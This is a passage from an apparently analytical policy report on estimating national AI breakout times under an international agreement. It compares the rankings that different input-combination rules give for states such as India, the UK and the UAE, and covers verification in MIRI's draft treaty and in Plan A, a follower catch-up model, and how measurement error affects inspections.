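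| Rule | What the United Kingdom needs to rank above India |
|---|---|
| Minimum | India has fewer than 240 frontier researchers, and the United Kingdom has more than India |
| σ = 0.5 | India has fewer than about 360, and the United Kingdom has enough more |
| Geometric mean | The United Kingdom has more than three times as many as India |
| Weighted sum | The United Kingdom has at least 490 more than India |

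With a σ of 0.5 or below, the order depends on whether India has a few hundred people who can train a frontier model. If it does, the United Kingdom would not rank ahead, however many researchers it had. At higher values of σ, the order depends on the size of the British advantage.

To find where the states swap ranks, the next calculation uses 400 frontier researchers for India, 2,000 for the United Kingdom and 100 for the UAE, which are also test values. The UAE has the chips from one full year of imports under its deal. Counting each chip as 2.5 H100s gives it a chip ratio of 7.6.

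| State | Chip ratio | Researcher ratio | Minimum | σ = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| United Kingdom | 0.48 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| UAE | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.23 | 3.89 |

The minimum and the weighted sum give exactly opposite orders. India leads under the minimum because it has no severe shortage, much like State A in the invented example. Under the weighted sum, the UAE comes first with a fifth of the researchers it needs. Each pair swaps at a different σ:

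| Pair | Ahead at low σ | Ahead at high σ | σ at which they swap | Input that moves the second state ahead | Swap with ratios capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and United States | China | United States | 0.42 | Chips, with money and power | Tie at every σ |
| India and United Kingdom | India | United Kingdom | 0.66 | Researchers | 1.9 |
| India and UAE | India | UAE | 0.92 | Chips | None |
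| United Kingdom and UAE | United Kingdom | UAE | 1.12 | Chips | None |

The cap removes every swap in the ranking that depends on a large surplus of chips. With a cap of 2, the UAE comes last under all four rules, since chips beyond twice the requirement no longer make up for its shortage of researchers. The choice of cap can therefore matter as much as that of σ, and an analyst who reports a weighted sum should give both.

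### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore can't be placed in these tables. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists companies that run computing facilities in South Korea, including Naver, Kakao, Samsung and SK Hynix, and notes that commercial providers have AI chips in Singapore, but it doesn't give the number of chips in either country.

Analysts can still work out what one state would need to outrank another in the test. Under the minimum rule, South Korea would need more than 33,000 H100e and more than 100 frontier researchers to rank above the UAE. Singapore would need more than 132,000 H100e and more than 400 researchers to rank above India. The Observer's weighted index puts Singapore third in the world and India 17th, but of the two, only India can be shown to have enough chips for the reference project.

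South Korea's results suggest that it has researchers who can train large models. La Nación reports that the country produced five notable AI models in 2025, behind only the United States (50) and China (30) in the figures it gives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major chip site there. South Korean companies may have rented chips abroad, or the models may have needed far less compute than the reference project. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) also explains that counts by country overlap, because a model with developers in several countries counts for each of them.

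### Different weights

The order of the United States, China and India on chips, power and money is the same under any set of weights. The minimum has no weights, so its rankings don't depend on them. The order of the other pairs depends on both the weights and σ.

With the same test values, India overtakes the United Kingdom if chips have more than 59 per cent of the weight under the geometric mean, or more than 77 per cent under the weighted sum. The spending data discussed earlier would leave up to two-thirds of the weight for compute. At two-thirds, India ranks ahead of the United Kingdom under the geometric mean but behind it under the weighted sum. The UAE stays ahead of the United Kingdom under the weighted sum as long as chips have at least 35 per cent of the weight.

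If China has more researchers than the United States, giving researchers more weight favours China. At a σ of 0.5, China moves ahead once the weight on researchers rises from 25 per cent to more than 38 per cent. Under the geometric mean, the weight would have to be about 79 per cent, which is hard to defend.

### A larger or smaller project

If a larger project needed twice as much of every input, every ratio and every output would halve. The ranking of states would stay the same unless the analyst had capped the ratios.

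A larger training run may not need more researchers, however. If the prohibited model takes ten times the chips, power and money but the same 500 researchers, the chip ratio is 6.5 for the United States, 0.9 for China and 0.15 for India. The United States now leads China at every σ, even if China has 3,000 researchers and the United States has 2,000, because compute has become China's scarcest input. Only the United States clearly has enough chips, though China's ratio would be 2.2 if the Institute for Progress is right about its chip stock.

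The same change affects the smaller states in a less obvious way:

| Rule | Order for the reference project | Order with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | India, United Kingdom, UAE | UAE, India, United Kingdom |
| Geometric mean | United Kingdom, UAE, India | United Kingdom, UAE, India |
| Weighted sum | UAE, United Kingdom, India | United Kingdom, UAE, India |

Under the minimum, the UAE rises from last to first. Its output stays at 0.2 because researchers are still its scarcest input, while a shortage of chips now limits India to 0.15 and the United Kingdom to 0.05. Under the weighted sum, the UAE falls behind the United Kingdom, even though the larger project needs far more chips, which the UAE has in abundance. Dividing all the chip ratios by ten shrinks the contribution of chips to every total, so researchers count for more. A harder computing requirement therefore makes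 the weighted sum less sensitive to chips, unless the analyst also raises the weight on chips.

The geometric mean ranks the states in the same order in both cases, because dividing one ratio by ten reduces every state's output by the same proportion. This makes it convenient for an agreement whose FLOP threshold may change, but it can't show how a higher threshold shifts the advantage from states with many researchers to states with many chips.

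At the other extreme, a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 330 H100e for 100 days and less than half a megawatt of power. All seven states probably have that many chips. Compute would then hardly distinguish them, and the ranking would depend on their skill in using it.

### Rented and foreign-owned chips

Chips on a state's territory may belong to someone else, and its own companies may have chips in other countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish a state's links to the AI supply chain through companies headquartered there from those through its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam's companies are linked to one, while its territory hosts four. They point out that neither kind of link proves government control.

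The United States leads in chips whether compute is counted by owner or by location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, almost the same as the share on American territory.

China has more than enough chips for the reference project with or without rented ones. For the project with ten times the compute, its ratio on ChinaTalk's estimate is 1.7 with rented chips and 1.0 without them, so it would have no margin without them. A breakout estimate should usually leave out rented chips, because the country that hosts them could cut off access. For example, NDTV describes an arrangement for ByteDance to use 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, which either Malaysia or the provider could end.

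Foreign-owned chips on a state's soil are harder to classify. A government that breaks an agreement could seize them, but it might lose the owner's engineers and software updates. India has a strong reason to consider seizing them, since ABP Live reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion of investment there. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* also finds that much of India's computing capacity is idle despite subsidised prices, so the government could take some of it over without disrupting many customers.

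India's chip ratio stays above 1 only if it can use most of the chips on its territory. It would fall short of the reference project's requirement if it lost about 31 per cent of them on the low estimate of 240,000 H100e, or about 53 per cent on the high estimate. No source gives the share that foreign companies own. If they owned two-thirds, roughly the three companies' share of announced investment, India would have between 80,000 and 117,000 H100e without those chips.

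At the lower end, India's chip ratio would be about the same as the United Kingdom's assumed ratio. If the United Kingdom also had more researchers, it would rank at least level with India under every rule, and the swap at a σ of 0.66 would disappear. But the same test might also lower the United Kingdom's chip ratio, since foreign companies may own many of the chips there too.

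## What each rule implies for an agreement and its inspectors

Inspectors can't watch everything, so negotiators have to decide which inputs to count and how quickly the other parties must be able to react. Most current proposals concentrate on chips, in effect using a bottleneck model with compute as the binding input. They deal with researchers by other means or hardly at all.

### Agreements that count chips

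The draft treaty with the limit of 10^24 FLOP comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments can verify such a limit because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier project needs thousands of them. Governments would locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They would monitor the chips they found and track new ones from the factory.

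A few hundred H100s can reach a limit this low in about three months, so inspections would fail if they missed many chips. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is already slightly above the limit. A state could therefore break the treaty within months without gaining a model more capable than one anyone can download.

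The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a much more distant endpoint. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. In their summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Verification equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

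The scenario assumes that a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e. At the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the secret project has about a two-hundredth of the compute used for legal AI research and development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, uses a larger figure of 3 million H100e, which is the amount hidden if inspectors miss 1.5 per cent of chips. Even then, he reports, the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

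Yet 500,000 H100e could finish the reference project in 33 days. Rodriguez and Cox may well be right that a secret project could not keep pace with the legal ones, but it could still train a particular prohibited model within weeks. A breakout time of "more than a decade" is therefore reassuring only if the parties to the agreement are willing to tolerate everything short of Plan A's endpoint.

### Researchers and leaked algorithms

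The MIRI draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can't count research the way they count chips, so they would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The ban matters because better methods would weaken the FLOP limit. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the limit three years from now would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft acknowledges that such advances could make the treaty less effective.

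Plan A does almost the opposite. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, calls openness the centre of the plan and quotes its promise to "let each other see all the AI research". Because this openness gives a secret project most of the new algorithms, the parties try to get most of their progress from larger training runs. A state that cheats needs people who can implement published methods, but perhaps few who can invent new ones.

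Some methods are harder to copy, such as large collections of training environments, or techniques that work only in very large runs. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research asks how governments could encourage the large-run techniques, which would help legal projects without helping secret ones. Critics worry that someone will publish a method so efficient that it works on modest hardware. Alexander expects better chips and algorithms to make modest hardware sufficient eventually. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, he argues, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few machines.

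Plan A also leaves a lot of compute in place. According to the AI Futures Project, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that this compute is "dry tinder", because governments could quickly redirect the chips to research if the deal broke down. A state with a tenth of the world's 200 million H100e would have about 120 times what the reference project requires, and it would also know the latest algorithms. Plan A could therefore make an open breakout very fast, even while making a secret one very slow. The AI Futures Project is considering a version that mainly limits compute, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

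### How a follower catches up

The earlier formulas divide a fixed amount of work by a speed. Gan instead models a leader and a follower whose speeds change as they go. For the leader:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

The exponent, 0.5, is the elasticity of progress with respect to compute. Four times the compute doubles the pace, and a tenth of the compute reduces it to 32 per cent. This elasticity measures diminishing returns and is different from σ. Better models help with research, so research productivity is ten times higher when the existing model surpasses human scientists in every field than when it automates machine-learning engineering.

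The follower also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's pace = own research + 0.106 × gap in capability, per month

Because the two terms are added, diffusion and the follower's own research are perfect substitutes, as in a weighted sum. If the leader stopped, a follower with no chips would still close half the gap in six and a half months. That seems too easy, since a lab needs compute to use what it learns. But the follower would never close the whole gap, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks.

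This slowing explains why a follower that is six months behind can need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If its own research goes at a constant speed, then:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. The ratio is 2 when u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81 per cent.

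The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the rates of research and diffusion to match them. The model produces only the later fall to 8.6 and then 5.7 months, which occurs because the scenario assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the catch-up time would stay the same, which is an argument for limiting the number of chips as well as their use.

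Gan also varies how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, while keeping it six months behind:

| Initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After two years of pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

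In the last row, the follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader. The lag is six months in every row, so the other parties can't tell from it alone how long they have to respond. Chinese labs' catch-up time may be near the top of the table if they owe much of their position to distillation, or near the middle or lower if they are simply efficient.

Gan's model has no separate input for researchers. It includes their number and skill in the follower's own research speed, so inspectors can't use it to tell a state that lacks chips from one that lacks experts. They would need another way to decide which of the two to watch.

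The model compares chip controls with keeping algorithms secret. Secrecy that halves diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Chip controls that cut the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthen it to 13.5 months, which would take a 44 per cent cut in its research compute at an elasticity of 0.5. The advantage of secrecy depends on the assumption that diffusion is so important, and Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost.

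The AI Futures Project expects a shortage of compute to slow research more than Gan does. It estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would go six times slower, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 8. The next table extends each assumption to the secret project's two-hundredth, supposing that every further tenfold cut has the same effect:

| Assumption | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Slowdown with a two-hundredth |
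|---|---|---|
| Gan's elasticity of 0.5 | 3.2 times | 14 times |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 3.5 times | 18 times |
| AI Futures Project, central estimate | 6 times | 62 times |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 8 times | 120 times |
| Strict bottleneck | 10 times | 200 times |

The assumptions give slowdowns that differ by a factor of about three for a moderate shortage and 14 for a severe one. Estimates are therefore least reliable for small secret projects, which inspectors worry about most. The slowdowns also don't account for leaked algorithms, which may be why Plan A's own estimate for a secret project is closer to one decade than to several.

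### What measurement errors do

The formulas also react differently to bad data. Suppose a state has exactly what the reference project requires of all four inputs, so every formula gives a breakout time of 12 months when the data are accurate. Analysts measure each input with a random error of about 30 per cent (a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm), as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that at least one measurement is too low is 15 in 16, and the bottleneck rule uses the lowest. That measurement is typically about a quarter below the truth, which raises the estimated breakout time to about 16 months.

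The problem grows with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the smallest measurement is typically 36 per cent too low and the estimated breakout time is 19 months. An analyst who divides chips into logic dies, memory and packaging may therefore make a state look slower just by measuring more inputs.

A weighted index averages the four measurements, which cancels much of their random error. Its estimate is typically within about 16 per cent of the true value, with almost no bias. This is an advantage when a state's inputs are evenly balanced.

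Hidden chips also make breakout look slower. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and news investigations of nearly 300,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate for the true total is more than twice that, or roughly a third of China's compute. Public sources can miss far more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a dataset of more than 500 systems, estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of existing AI supercomputing. Applied to the balanced state, these errors have the following effects:

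| Error | Breakout time under the minimum (months) | Under the weighted sum (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Random error of 30 per cent in each input | About 16 | About 12 |
| Analysts miss a third of the chips | 18 | 13.1 |
| Analysts find only 15 per cent of the chips | 80 | 15.2 |

The weighted sum looks much better here only because chips have little influence on it. It would change just as little if the chips really were missing, as in the earlier example of State B without any chips. An index can therefore make a state look much closer to breakout than it is.

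If one input is far scarcer than the rest, random error no longer biases the bottleneck rule. State B's chip ratio is a twelfth of its next-lowest ratio, so an error of 30 per cent won't make another input look scarcer. The estimate is then as accurate as the chip count, and ranges from about 90 to 160 months. Inspectors can improve it by counting chips more carefully, but not by getting better figures for power or money.

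Gan's model gives an idea of what a wrong estimate costs. In its example, a state decides whether to cheat by weighing the gain against the chance that inspectors find out in time. The inspection effort that deters it is:

expected findings per month = 0.383 ÷ response time in months

With 12 months to respond, inspectors need a rate of 0.032, which gives them a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. If analysts overestimate the time at 24 months, inspectors will halve that rate, their chance will fall to 17 per cent, and cheating will become worthwhile. If analysts underestimate it at six months, inspectors will appear to need a rate of 0.064. The two countries would pay for no more than 0.056, so they would reject an agreement that could have worked. Gan chose the values behind these rates for illustration, but both kinds of error do harm in any agreement with paid inspections.

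### When a bottleneck disappears

Under the bottleneck rule, a breakout estimate stays long only while the shortage lasts. If State B raises its chip ratio from 0.1 to 1.2, its breakout time falls from 120 months to 10. The state doesn't need more researchers, power stations or money, because it already had enough.

The date of the change matters too. Until the chips arrive, B works at a tenth of the reference speed, and afterwards at 1.2 times that speed:

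| When B gets the chips | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| After 4 months | 13.7 |
| After 12 months | 21 |
| After 24 months | 32 |
| Never | 120 |

Finke bases the recommended four-month notice period on a case in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. Finke warns that construction could get faster, especially if the agreement restricts runs that need only a small data centre.

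Governments can also end a chip shortage by changing a rule. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would cut the American advantage in chips produced in 2026 at least threefold, from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes orders by three Chinese companies for 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, enough to more than double China's stock of that model. A breakout estimate that depends on export controls should also give the breakout time without them.

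How much a state gains from more chips depends on its next-scarcest input. State B gains a lot because its other ratios are all at least 1.2. If its researcher ratio were 0.15, the same chips would cut its breakout time only from 120 months to 80. Inspectors therefore need to watch the scarcest input and know which is next-scarcest. In a state like B, they need to watch imports, chip factories and data centres, then check the number of researchers and the money left over. In a state like C, which is short of researchers, they need to watch who joins its labs and whether AI agents can do researchers' work.

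In the United States, power could be the next bottleneck. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100e. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would need 38 gigawatts. Even at the 0.8 kilowatts of newer chips, they would need about 22, slightly more than all American data centres used on average in 2024. Inspectors could then learn a lot about how fast such a project could go from new power plants and grid connections, but little from counting more chips.

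Inspectors may also want to watch an input that is easier to see, even if it isn't scarce. Plan A's secret project would draw between 400 and 700 megawatts. A country with abundant electricity could easily supply that much power, but would find it harder to hide.

### One number or a range

Analysts don't know σ, so the simplest way to report breakout times honestly is in a table that gives them at several values of σ, like the earlier one for States A, B and C. Such a table shows which estimates depend on σ. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain, which is a good reason not to reduce the team's views to one date.

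Negotiators can reasonably object to a range of estimates, because a treaty has one notice period and one inspection schedule, and a government that wants looser terms will quote whichever end of the range suits it. Public debate about the Iran deal focused on a breakout time of one year, although serious estimates varied. Nuclear inspectors also use an agreed quantity of uranium-235, and the parties to an AI agreement could similarly agree on a value of σ. But the nuclear quantity is based on physics, and nobody yet has the evidence needed to estimate σ, so the parties would mostly be choosing its value by negotiation.

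Negotiators can avoid much of the argument by first deciding how long they need to respond. If they need nine months, State B's breakout time is long enough under every formula, since the shortest estimate, from the weighted sum, is 10 months. If they need 14 months, it is long enough only when σ is below about 1.2. Experts then have to judge whether σ is above or below that value, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

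If the parties still want one number for the inspection schedule, the shortest plausible breakout time is the safer choice, provided they can afford the inspections it implies. They should print it with the σ, the binding input, and the breakout time if that input stopped being scarce. They should also date the estimate, because in Gan's scenario a 12-month estimate is more than three months too long after a year, even if both countries have complied.
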